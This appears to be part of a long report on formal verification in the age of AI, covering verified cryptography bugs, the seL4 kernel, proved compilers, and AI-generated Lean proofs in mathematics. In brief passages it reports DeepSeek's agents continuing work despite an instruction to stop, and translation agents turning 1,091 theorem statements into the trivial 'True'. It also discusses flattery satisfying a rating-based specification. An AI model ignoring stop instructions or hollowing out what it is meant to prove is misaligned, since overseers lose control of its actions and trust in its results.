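after: Q₁ and Q₂ and … and Qₙ

The function must cope with any caller's input and satisfy all of their needs.

Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four AI-written systems totaling 277,000 lines and 8,549 functions. The run took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, or about 400,000 tokens per function. It found 522 new bugs, each confirmed by a test that triggered it. In one of the four systems, a C compiler, FM-Agent found 339 bugs, while a simpler version that took its specifications from each function's own code and skipped the step-by-step reasoning found 57.

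FM-Agent's specifications are in English, though, and a language model judges whether the code meets them, so the system produces no proofs. The bug counts don't measure how many of the 8,549 specifications were right. Functions at the top of a program have no callers, so for those FM-Agent relies on the code and on documents such as the C standard or, for a new kind of system, documents that the developers write.

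### Thirteen bugs around verified code

A public dispute in 2026 showed how specifications go wrong in practice. Cryspen maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. The library includes a version of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. In October 2025, *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, by Cryspen's chief research scientist (Bhargavan, 2025), described this version as formally verified for correctness, among other properties.

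On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software, an auditing firm run by the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, published *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, which reported security flaws in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries. One of the worst was another integer overflow. A 32-bit counter gave each encrypted message a number that must never repeat, but after enough messages it wrapped round to zero, repeating the numbers and allowing an attacker to recover or forge messages.

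Bhargavan replied a week later that bugs in verified libraries tend to appear in the parts without proofs, and admitted to having written one of these bugs. So far, Bhargavan added, nobody had found any in the verified code. The firm answered with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which reports two errors in the ML-KEM specification and a false lemma in a proof. Five days later came Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026), about ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts 13 bugs in all:

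| Where the error was | Bugs | Example | Did the running program go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without a proof | 9 | The message counter that wraps round to zero | Yes |
| Specification | 2 | A wrong rounding constant | No |
| Proof | 1 | A lemma that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | No |
| Assumptions about the processor | 1 | The product of x and y defined as x times x | No |
| Running code with a checked proof | 0 | | |

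The rounding error is easy to follow. ML-KEM compresses numbers from 0 to 3,328 into d bits and later expands them again. Both steps divide and round to the nearest whole number, which a program can do by adding half the divisor before dividing. Compression divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Expansion divides by 2ᵈ, so it should add 2ᵈ⁻¹, but whoever wrote the specification used 1,664 again:

specification: (3,329x + 1,664) / 2ᵈ, rounded down

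standard: (3,329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down

For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 and the standard gives 0. A single test with x = 0 would have caught this error. Cryspen's running code uses the correct formula.

With this bug, the code and the specification give different answers, so a sound checker would have rejected any proof that they agree, and someone would have had to find out why. Symbolic Software was therefore wrong about this bug when it wrote that even finished proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. Cryspen's build settings, however, made F\* accept the relevant files without checking their proofs. Similar settings let the false lemma pass unchecked, in a file that Cryspen's status page listed as fully proved.

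The multiplication error is more worrying because running every proof would not have exposed it. The ML-DSA proofs rely on unproved facts about multiplication that match what a real processor does but contradict the faulty definition. F\* hides the definition from its solver, so ordinary proofs use only those facts and may well be sound in practice. But any claim can be proved from a contradiction, so a hostile generator that found this one could in principle prove a false claim.

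None of the 13 bugs was in running code with a checked proof, so Bhargavan was right about the running code. Symbolic Software was also right that the specifications and proofs contained errors, and that Cryspen had listed proofs as complete when its tools were not checking them. Cryspen sells verification and Symbolic Software sells audits, so both have a commercial interest in the argument. Cryspen fixed the two faults in the running ML-DSA code in March and credited their discoverer. Kobeissi found the same kinds of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differ a good deal in how clearly they document what is proved and whether they rerun the proofs automatically.

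Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, has since turned to hax in *The Verification Facade* (2026). Hax translates Cryspen's Rust code into F\* for proof, so it is part of the trusted base. If it makes a mistake, the proof may be about a different program from the one that runs.

### False confidence and cheap revision

In an Inc. Russia article about verification startups, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run Proofcraft, warn that developers who have AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security. The contest programs that passed with a weak or copied specification are examples of what they fear.

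The same article reports that the testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more flaws in the verified code. Will Wilson, who heads the company, adds that a proof doesn't protect against failing hardware or user mistakes. The article doesn't describe the flaws, so they could have been in the specifications, unproved code or assumptions. Antithesis also sells the kind of testing that found them. Still, the story fits the Cryspen case, where most of the damaging bugs were in code the proofs didn't cover.

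One reader made a good reply to this pessimism in a comment under Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. The reader argued that when proofs are easy to produce, the specification is still laborious for people to write, but it becomes much easier to revise. When a proof takes years, people may discover a flawed definition only after building thousands of lines on it. If a proof takes an afternoon, they can write a rough specification, see what fails and try again.

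Signal's engineers already work this way on protocols. Bhargavan describes how Cryspen helped them write the first models of a new encryption protocol for ProVerif, a tool that searches for proofs automatically. The engineers then updated the models on their own through several revisions of the design, checking each time whether a change had broken a security property. When proofs take little effort, it is also practical to test a specification by proving small theorems about it, such as "expanding zero gives zero".

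Failed proofs help most when a specification is too strict or wrong, because correct code then fails to verify and somebody investigates. If the specification is too weak, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Revision also takes time. Changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the xv6 project.

### Jobs that have no specification

Compilers, protocols and ciphers suit proof because people have already described precisely what they should do. A programming language has rules for what each program means, a cipher has a published standard, and a protocol has a list of things an attacker must not learn. Advice, persuasion and anything else whose value depends on its effect on people have no such description, although parts of the software around them may:

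| Output | What a specification can cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The compiled program does what the source code requires | Whether the source code does what its author wanted |
| Cipher | The output matches the standard | Whether the standard is secure |
| Protocol | No attacker of a described kind learns the key | Attackers of other kinds |
| Social media service | Only permitted accounts can read a post | What reading it does to people |
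| Medical advice | The dose stays under a set limit | Whether the patient gets better |

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that proof closes the gap between the specification and the program, but not the gap between the world and the specification. Attackers can still exploit that second gap, or side channels, which leak information through things like the time a program takes. Even for ciphers, Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program is free of such leaks, because a compiler can turn code that always takes the same time into code that doesn't.

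The second gap is wide for ordinary applications. Experts quoted in *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (The Indian Express, 2026) warn that correctness is harder to define for software such as a social media service than for mathematics. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application.

Suppose someone asks an AI whether to accept a job offer. To specify good advice, a developer would have to define what is good for this person and predict how each choice would turn out. The developer could substitute something measurable, such as "the user rates the answer highly", but flattery meets that condition, just as an empty list meets a careless sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order. Persuasion is as hard to specify, because specifying that a text must not mislead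 its readers requires a model of what they believe before and after reading it.

People disagree about how much of the world formal models could eventually describe. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. One reply cites the physicist Sean Carroll's case that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. Even if Carroll is right, nobody can calculate from particle physics whether a drug will make a patient ill, and the equations don't define which outcomes count as harm. A proof about a drug would have to use a simpler model, and errors in that model would carry over to the proof's conclusions.

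Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to turn what neural networks learn into provable code assumes that a system that releases only proved outputs can compete with a general one. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that the idea is uncompetitive because explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. It says people should use explicit software where it performs better, but that AI will still do the remaining work and the risks from that AI will remain.

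On present evidence the objection is right about general assistants. A system limited to proved outputs could compete in the markets for compilers, cryptographic libraries and perhaps chip designs, but it couldn't answer the question about the job offer, because there is no theorem to prove. People would still want a general system for the rest of the market. A developer could prove some properties of the software around a general model, for instance that the software never sends a conversation to a third party, without proving anything about the model's advice.

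The FAR.AI piece also argues that an AI restricted to being a tool won't stay one, because somebody can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks for a robot's best next action, carries out the answer and asks again. This objection is weaker against a verified-output system, which would not release a plan for the robot unless somebody had specified what the robot may do. The robot's owner would have to write that specification or use a general system that doesn't need one.

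## Whether proved software runs as fast and does as much

A buyer with a good specification and free proofs might still prefer unproved software. Programmers often simplify a program to prove it correct, and the result may run slower or do less than its rivals.

### How an optimisation adds to the proof

The scheduler in seL4, which decides which program runs next, is a simple example. The abstract specification lets the kernel pick any program that is ready to run. Looking through every program each time would be the simplest method, but it would be slow, so the C code keeps queues of the programs that are ready. Each program's record also shows whether it is ready, so the kernel stores the same fact twice. Somebody then has to prove that the two copies always agree and that nothing else in the kernel can damage the queues.

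The scheduler can be made faster still by moving programs in and out of its queues less often. A program that sends a message and waits for the reply is usually ready again almost immediately, so taking it out of a queue and putting it back wastes time. seL4 avoids most of this work, as Heiser and Elphinstone (2016) explain in *L4 Microkernels*. A program that wakes up can run at once, and it joins a queue only if the kernel interrupts it. The proof must then show that every ready program is either in a queue or running now, instead of showing that every ready program is in a queue. Any other proof that relied on the simpler fact has to change too.

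Many optimisations store a result, reorder some steps or treat a common case separately, and somebody has to prove for each one that the program still gives the right answer.

seL4 also has a shortcut for the most common kind of message, a short one to a program that is already waiting for it. The shortcut makes all its checks first and updates memory in a different order from the ordinary code, so the team had to prove that the order makes no difference. Klein and colleagues report 287 lines of C for the shortcut and 5,913 lines of proof, which took one experienced engineer about five months of work. They measured its speed in processor cycles on an ARM chip:

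| Version | Cycles per message |
|---|---|
| seL4, before the shortcut had a proof | 224 |
| seL4, after fixing bugs that the proof exposed | 259 |
| seL4, proved and tuned further | 227 |
| seL4, fastest unproved version | 188 |
| A rival kernel with a shortcut in hand-written assembly | 206 |

The proved version took 21 percent longer than the fastest unproved version and 10 percent longer than the rival. The gap with the rival is about the limit the team had set, which was a 10 percent loss against the fastest kernels. Heiser and Elphinstone report that seL4 beat every other kernel on this chip by about 10 percent, but their figure of 188 cycles is for a version that Klein and colleagues list as unproved.

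Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to proving the faster version. But the remaining gains were small and often depended on a particular processor, and each would have needed more proof work. The proved code therefore remained slower than the best experimental code. For most buyers this hardly matters, because 39 cycles on that chip is less than a tenth of a microsecond. In Heiser and Elphinstone's experience, switching between programs is rarely a problem when it takes a few hundred cycles, but becomes one when it takes thousands.

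seL4's *Performance*, a web page from November 2026, makes the much stronger claim that the kernel is two to ten times as fast as any other microkernel on key benchmarks. The page gives detailed figures only for seL4, so readers can't use it to check the comparison.

### What seL4 left out

seL4 is also small. Heiser and Elphinstone count about 10,200 lines for it, compared with 23,000 for Pistachio and 37,600 for Fiasco.OC, another kernel in the family. Even 9,000 lines pushed the limits of what the team could prove, so they had a strong reason to leave things out. They made several choices that eased the proof:

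| Choice | How it eased the proof | What users or programmers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts stay off in the kernel, except at a few chosen points | Most operations finish without interference | Urgent events may have to wait |
| Applications decide how to use the kernel's memory | The proof covers only the mechanism | Somebody else has to write the policy |
| Kernel code runs on one core at a time | Steps on different cores cannot interleave | Some of the speed of a multicore processor |
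| Programmers avoid some features of C, such as calls through function pointers | The proof tools can handle the code | Convenient ways to write some functions |

Some of this comes from the design of L4 kernels rather than from proof. L4 kernels had always been small, and unproved ones also kept interrupts mostly off because that makes the average operation faster. Fiasco's developers once allowed interrupts throughout the kernel, then largely went back to the older design.

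The loss is clearest with multicore processors. An unproved L4 kernel had supported several processors in the 1990s, but in 2016 Heiser and Elphinstone still listed multicore support as an unresolved problem for verification. They were exploring a design in which one lock would let only one core in a group run kernel code at a time. Most of the single-core proof would still apply, but it would not cover the lock. AI may have reduced the need to simplify kernels for proof, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents proved the eight-core xv6 kernel with almost no changes to its code.

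People still design systems with later proof in mind. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) presents LionsOS, an operating system for embedded devices that runs on seL4. Its architecture is static, meaning that developers fix the system's parts when they build it, and they keep each part simple. A static design suits a machine with one job but would not suit a laptop whose owner keeps installing new programs.

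### A proved compiler against GCC

The slowdown from missing optimisations is easier to measure in compilers, because two compilers can translate the same program. Each optimisation in CompCert needs a proof or a proved validator, while those in GCC, a widely used free compiler, need neither.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared CompCert 3.17 with GCC 15.2. On 29 small test programs, CompCert's code took 26 percent longer to run on average than GCC's. The difference was 1 percent for the database SQLite, but CompCert's version of a particle simulation took more than twice as long as GCC's.

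CompCert also does not support all of C. Only six programs in SPEC CPU2026, a standard set of programs for measuring speed, are written entirely in C and stay within the part it supports. CompCert passes some data structures between functions in its own way, so 20 test programs gave unreliable output when they combined code compiled by CompCert with code compiled by GCC.

Wang and colleagues then used AI to improve the compiler. They first moved it from Rocq to Lean, partly because AI has become very good at writing Lean proofs. One expert directed many agents working in parallel, and the move took about six weeks. It turned 149,000 lines of Rocq into 392,000 lines of Lean.

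The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements before most of the proofs. The first audit found that 1,091 of the theorem statements had become `True`, which is trivial to prove and guarantees nothing. Reviewing and repairing the translation used about 59 percent of the recorded tokens. Of the 4,908 obligations, 170 already had proofs. Agents then proved 4,267 automatically, and the expert guided them through the last 471. The expert sent 1,071 messages but suggested a technical solution in only three.

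The move did not make compiled programs faster, and the Lean compiler took about twice as long to compile them. Its advantage appeared when Wang and colleagues gave three AI models 24 hours each to improve the Lean version and another 24 to improve the Rocq version. The models could add or change optimisations as long as they kept the correctness theorem and limited the extra compilation time. The table gives the reduction in running time compared with the original CompCert.

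| Model | Lean, small programs | Rocq, small programs | Lean, SPEC | Rocq, SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.7% | 2.3% | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5.0% | 0.8% | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

GPT-6 Astra added three optimisations to the Lean version, each with a proof, and none to the Rocq version. One of the three, loop unrolling, copies the body of a loop so that other optimisations have a longer stretch of code to improve. Astra proved that its method of copying code never changes what a program does, whatever rule the compiler uses to choose what to copy, so it could adjust the rule without another proof. It also used the same proof for a second optimisation.

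DeepSeek made the SPEC programs 8.9 percent faster without adding any new proved optimisation. It mostly improved the rules for using existing ones, and changed only 136 lines of the Lean version. Part of CompCert's disadvantage was therefore poor tuning, which takes little new proof to fix.

Dividing these results by GCC's shows how much of the gap Astra closed:

| Program | Original CompCert's time ÷ GCC's | Improved Lean version's time ÷ GCC's |
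|---|---|---|
| 29 small programs, average | 1.26 | 1.11 |
| Fluid simulation (LBM) | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Particle simulation (Neutron) | 2.19 | 2.11 |
| Heat simulation (TeaLeaf) | 1.59 | 1.42 |
| Molecular modelling (NAB) | 1.52 | 1.37 |
| Compression (Zstd) | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| Database (SQLite) | 1.01 | 0.91 |

Astra closed more than half the gap on the small programs, and its version of SQLite ran faster than GCC's. The particle simulation still took twice as long. These ratios are rough because they combine measurements from different days, including single runs of the SPEC programs.

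The gains may also be smaller on other software, since the models tuned the compiler on the same programs used to measure it. Across all the tests, Astra's final version was 10.5 percent faster than the original CompCert but only about 9 percent faster than the Lean version it started from, so part of the improvement predates the campaign. With one campaign per model in each language, nobody can tell how much of Lean's advantage comes from Lean itself. DeepSeek's results are even weaker evidence, because its agents came across records of earlier optimisation work and carried on despite an instruction to stop.

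### Paying for speed in Djinnlang

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a language in which people write only specifications. An AI writes the program and its proofs, and Dafny checks them. For example, a person can specify the largest number in a list by requiring that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger.

A Djinnlang function's specification must allow exactly one output for every valid input. Write q(x, a) for "a is an acceptable output for input x". The AI has to prove that an acceptable output always exists, and that there is never more than one:

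for all valid x, and all a and b: q(x, a) and q(x, b) ⟹ a = b

All accepted programs then give the same answers, but each can be as slow as the AI makes it. This makes the setting good for studying speed.

With AI help, Henniger and colleagues wrote specifications for a Sudoku solver, a compression program and an interpreter for a small programming language. The specifications total 317 lines and produce 256 proof obligations. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each implemented all three programs and proved every obligation, then had one round to make them faster. The researchers kept a change only if the proofs still passed and the program ran faster.

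Fable's first versions cost about $360 at list prices, including $236 for the compression program. Optimisation cost another $666, including $546 for the interpreter. The whole job took Fable 21 hours. Astra did everything in 33 minutes for about $47, but its programs were much slower. The table gives running times in seconds.

| Task | Fable, first version | Fable, optimised | Astra, optimised | Astra's optimised time ÷ Fable's |
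|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | 47.84 | 368 |
| 3,000 Sudoku puzzles | 0.40 | 0.31 | 4.31 | 14 |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | 25.63 | 41 |
| Compressing 2 MB of DNA data | 0.33 | 0.24 | 28.55 | 119 |
| Compressing 1 MB of repetitive data | 0.32 | 0.12 | 3.26 | 27 |
| Interpreter, one billion steps | 76.9 | 18.5 | 189.3 | 10 |
| Interpreter, Ackermann function | 27.7 | 6.5 | 714.5 | 110 |
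| Interpreter, finding primes | 23.6 | 6.6 | 61.7 | 9 |

Henniger and colleagues describe the programs from the cheap run as "three to four hundred times slower", but the gap was that large only on the hard Sudoku puzzles. On the other tasks, Astra's optimised programs were 9 to 119 times slower than Fable's. Astra's first versions were worse, with the Sudoku solver hitting the 15-minute time limit and the compression program crashing on all three files.

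A proved program can be hundreds of times slower than another proved program that meets the same specification, so a buyer can't infer anything about a program's speed from its proof. This comparison does not measure the verification tax, because the programs on both sides have proofs and the researchers did not time unproved versions.

It also gives some idea of what speed costs. Making the interpreter about four times faster cost $546. Its code grew from 257 to 1,440 lines and its proof from 655 to 2,564 lines, with the AI writing all of the new proof. Making the compression program between 1.4 and 2.7 times faster cost $84.

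But most of the difference between the two models existed before the optimisation round. Fable's first versions beat Astra's optimised ones on every task, but Fable had put far more work into them, and Henniger and colleagues don't know whether Astra would have caught up with the same budget. They suggest using a cheap version while testing a program and paying for a fast one later.

For software that many people use, the price is low. Building Djinnlang's own compiler took Astra 1.4 billion tokens, which the researchers price at $1,950. At that rate, Astra's 24-hour campaign on the Lean version of CompCert, which used 454 million tokens, would have cost about $630. Every program compiled with the improved version could benefit.

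Spending more cannot yet add everything that Djinnlang leaves out. Parts of a program cannot run at the same time and share memory, the kind of concurrency that made seL4 hard to prove. The language has no way to specify speed, so an accepted program might be very slow on certain inputs, which an attacker could exploit. It also does not rule out timing leaks in code that handles secret keys.

### When proof makes code faster

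Programmers can sometimes use a proof to justify an optimisation that would otherwise be too risky. seL4's developers did this when they reordered the message shortcut by hand, relying on proved invariants that a compiler could not have worked out.

The best examples come from cryptography. The Project Everest team expected few companies to accept slower encryption for a stronger guarantee, so they set out to match the speed of OpenSSL, a widely used unproved library. The hardest case was AES-GCM, a method of encrypting data and detecting tampering that protects more than 91 percent of secure web traffic.

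The team's first proved version in assembly was 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's but 3,670 times faster than a proved version in plain C, partly because it used special processor instructions for AES. OpenSSL's code is faster because it encrypts six blocks of data in parallel while it authenticates earlier ones. It mixes the instructions for the two jobs so thoroughly that even experts struggle to follow them. One team member spent two days convinced that the code was wrong in a rare case before finding an invariant that showed it was right. After a lot of work, the team proved OpenSSL's code as written, and the proved version ran at least as fast as the original.

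Proof helped to make a new optimisation acceptable for Curve25519, which two computers can use to agree on a secret key. In 2017, researchers used new Intel instructions to make Curve25519 much faster. The browser maker Mozilla and the developers of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, were interested until tests exposed several bugs. The Everest team then built and proved its own version with the same instructions. When the team published it, it was faster than any other known version, proved or unproved, and its speed and proof together helped to get it into commercial products.

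EverCrypt, the team's combined library, checks what the processor supports and picks the fastest compatible version of an algorithm. All the versions are proved against the same specification, so the choice can't change the result.

The team later found an easier way to prove code like OpenSSL's AES-GCM. They wrote a clean version, with encryption and authentication in separate blocks, and proved it in a third as many lines. A program then rearranged the instructions in small steps, each with a proof that it preserves the code's meaning. To the team's surprise, the clean version was faster on some older processors.

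A search program tried many arrangements of the code for each generation of processor, and the best ones ran up to 27 percent faster than OpenSSL. Without proofs, maintaining a separate hand-tuned version for every processor would be too much work.

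## Mathematics, where proved and unproved answers compete

Buyers rarely get to choose between proved and unproved versions of the same program, but in mathematics an AI can answer the same question either way. It can write a proof in prose, which people must check, or in Lean, which software checks. Since 2024, both kinds of system have attempted the same contests and some of the same open problems, so mathematics gives the most direct evidence of what an AI loses when its proofs must be machine-checked.

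### Silver in Lean, gold in prose

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for students under 20, has six problems worth seven points each. The Putnam is a twelve-problem exam for university students.

| Contest | System | Form of proof | Problems solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | Lean and a geometry language | 4 of 6 | Two to three days |
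| Olympiad 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Prose | 5 of 6 | Within the time limit |
| Olympiad 2025 | Unreleased model (OpenAI) | Prose | 5 of 6 | Within the time limit |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver (Axiom Math) | Lean | 12 of 12 | 8 in exam time, 4 in the following days |

Google's two results seem to clearly favor systems that write proofs in prose. The 2024 systems needed people to translate the problems into formal language, then took days of computing to reach the silver-medal standard. The 2025 model read the problems in English and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. In Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the mathematician Sang-il Oum attributes the difference to Gemini's ability to cite known theorems, as a mathematician would, whereas AlphaProof had to prove from scratch any theorem missing from Lean's library.

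But Lean explains only part of the gap. Gemini was a year newer, and AlphaProof spent some of its time inventing and solving millions of similar problems for practice, which Lean does not require. AlphaProof also solved a problem that only five of 609 human contestants solved.

Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the startup's Lean system, AxiomProver, eventually solved all twelve problems from the December 2025 Putnam exam. The company received the problems as the exam began. The first three it solved each took 110 to 185 minutes and 6 to 8 million tokens, according to its *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. The longest of those three proofs has 1,333 lines, for a problem that a good student might answer in a page or two.

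In July 2026, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots.note-3.0 solved all six olympiad problems, the first perfect AI scores that the organisers had graded. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. An investor reported perfect scores for four more models, including one from Axiom Math, but Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) points out that AI agents graded those. The olympiad is now too easy to show whether working in Lean still reduces a system's ability.

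### 722 manuscripts, fewer than half with Lean code

Open problems are a harder test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

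About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* reports that one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that paper's construction. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

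A rule that OpenAI could publish only results with Lean proofs would have stopped all three. It would also have held back about 390 others, because 55 percent of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean proof. If the three were the only faulty papers, the rule would have delayed about 130 sound papers for each faulty one, but there are probably more than three. OpenAI had to revise another 14 manuscripts, some of which needed repairs to their proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the papers without Lean proofs.

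Publishing unproved results saved OpenAI time but left the checking to everyone else. Buzzard looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been an easy compromise. Readers would have known where to start, and OpenAI could have released the rest as it proved them.

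Lean code that accompanies a manuscript doesn't always check its main theorem. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Buzzard's post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main result, but a reader who saw the code could wrongly assume it had.

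### Seventeen hours after eighty-eight

Few people have measured how much work a formal proof adds to a prose answer for the same problem. The best figures come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents working at once took about 88 hours to find the argument. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found it, then produced and checked a Lean proof in another 17 hours.

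The formal step therefore added 19 percent to the elapsed time. The announcement doesn't give the step's computing cost, which could be a much smaller or larger share of the total. The 17 hours may also include more than translation. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, GPT-6 Astra worked out some of the Lean proof itself, and nobody has formally checked the paper's argument.

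Cook compared the 17 hours with a rule of thumb from 2005, that a person needs a 40-hour week to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. The mathematician Floris van Doorn gives a similar estimate in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, of several days to several weeks for a one-page textbook proof. Cook assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so OpenAI's 166-page paper would need:

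166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours

Cook concluded that the cost had fallen by four orders of magnitude. That is too generous, because 17 hours on many machines may cost far more than 17 hours of one person's time. A reader of the post put the computing bill at one or two million dollars, about a tenth of what people would have charged. The reader gave no source for the bill, and the factor of 20 is a guess, so even the tenfold saving is very uncertain.

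Formalising results in bulk also seems harder than formalising one. Quartz (2026) reports that in August OpenAI published solutions to ten old problems, all with complete Lean proofs. In October it had hundreds of results, and Buzzard's impression is that it published them before all the formalisations were complete.

### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about a function whose zeros determine how prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It came with a four-page note but no conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is because a printed proof would be far too long for anyone to check. The proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 220 days a year,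 would take about 27 years.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. The day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. Con-leche has a formal proof that it cannot accept a wrong proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

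People still had to check that the code proved the intended theorem. Sutherland confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also tested whether equivalent statements would follow from the proof, a good way to catch a mistake in a definition. These checks went quickly because Mathlib already contained the statement of the hypothesis.

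Alpöge's formal proof, at 17 million lines, was quicker to check than a rival proof written without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft of the rival proof with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it after Lean's checkers had finished with Alpöge's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

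The proof has not yet given mathematicians an explanation they fully understand. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments and that researchers are now trying to extract shorter explanations from the code. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and noted that no human fully understands it yet. Someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true does not need the explanation, and neither does the user of a proved program.

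### Sixteen million lines to build on

AlphaProof's trouble with missing theorems should shrink as the libraries grow. In November, Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, by Mehta, reports that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. At the old rate of 40 hours per page, this would have taken about 174 person-years, and probably more, because the Stacks Project is much more advanced than an undergraduate textbook.

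Axiom gave its agents a loose structure and let them find tasks they could do in parallel. The hard part was keeping thousands of linked definitions and theorems consistent. Lean had little algebraic geometry before, so anyone proving a new result in the field had to build the foundations as well. They can now start from Axiom's library, which spreads the work of building it over every later proof that uses it.

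That holds only if the library is good. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. The worry is reasonable, since a checker will accept a clumsy definition as readily as a convenient one, and every later proof then has to work around it.

### Prose first, formal proof afterwards

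OpenAI's system found its Navier–Stokes argument and left the Lean proof for later. This order has become common, and it removes much of the handicap that AlphaProof had in 2024. A model can search in ordinary language, cite known theorems and drop bad ideas early, and it needs a complete formal proof only for the ideas that work. Individual mathematicians can also formalize papers they have already written. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model.

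Discovery then goes as fast as it would without formal proof, but publication may be slower. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on related fluid equations at the same time as OpenAI, held back one result because its Lean verification was unfinished, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Researchers who insist on a formal proof before publishing risk losing priority to others who publish without one.

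Some groups write the formal proof first and the explanation afterwards. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that AxiomProver translates a problem into Lean and proves it there, sometimes in about 24 hours for an open research problem, and people then write the explanation. AI can now help write the explanation too. OpenAI had withheld a 1,147-page document on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. Within hours of a committee releasing only the Lean code, other groups began using AI agents to derive readable accounts from it, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*.

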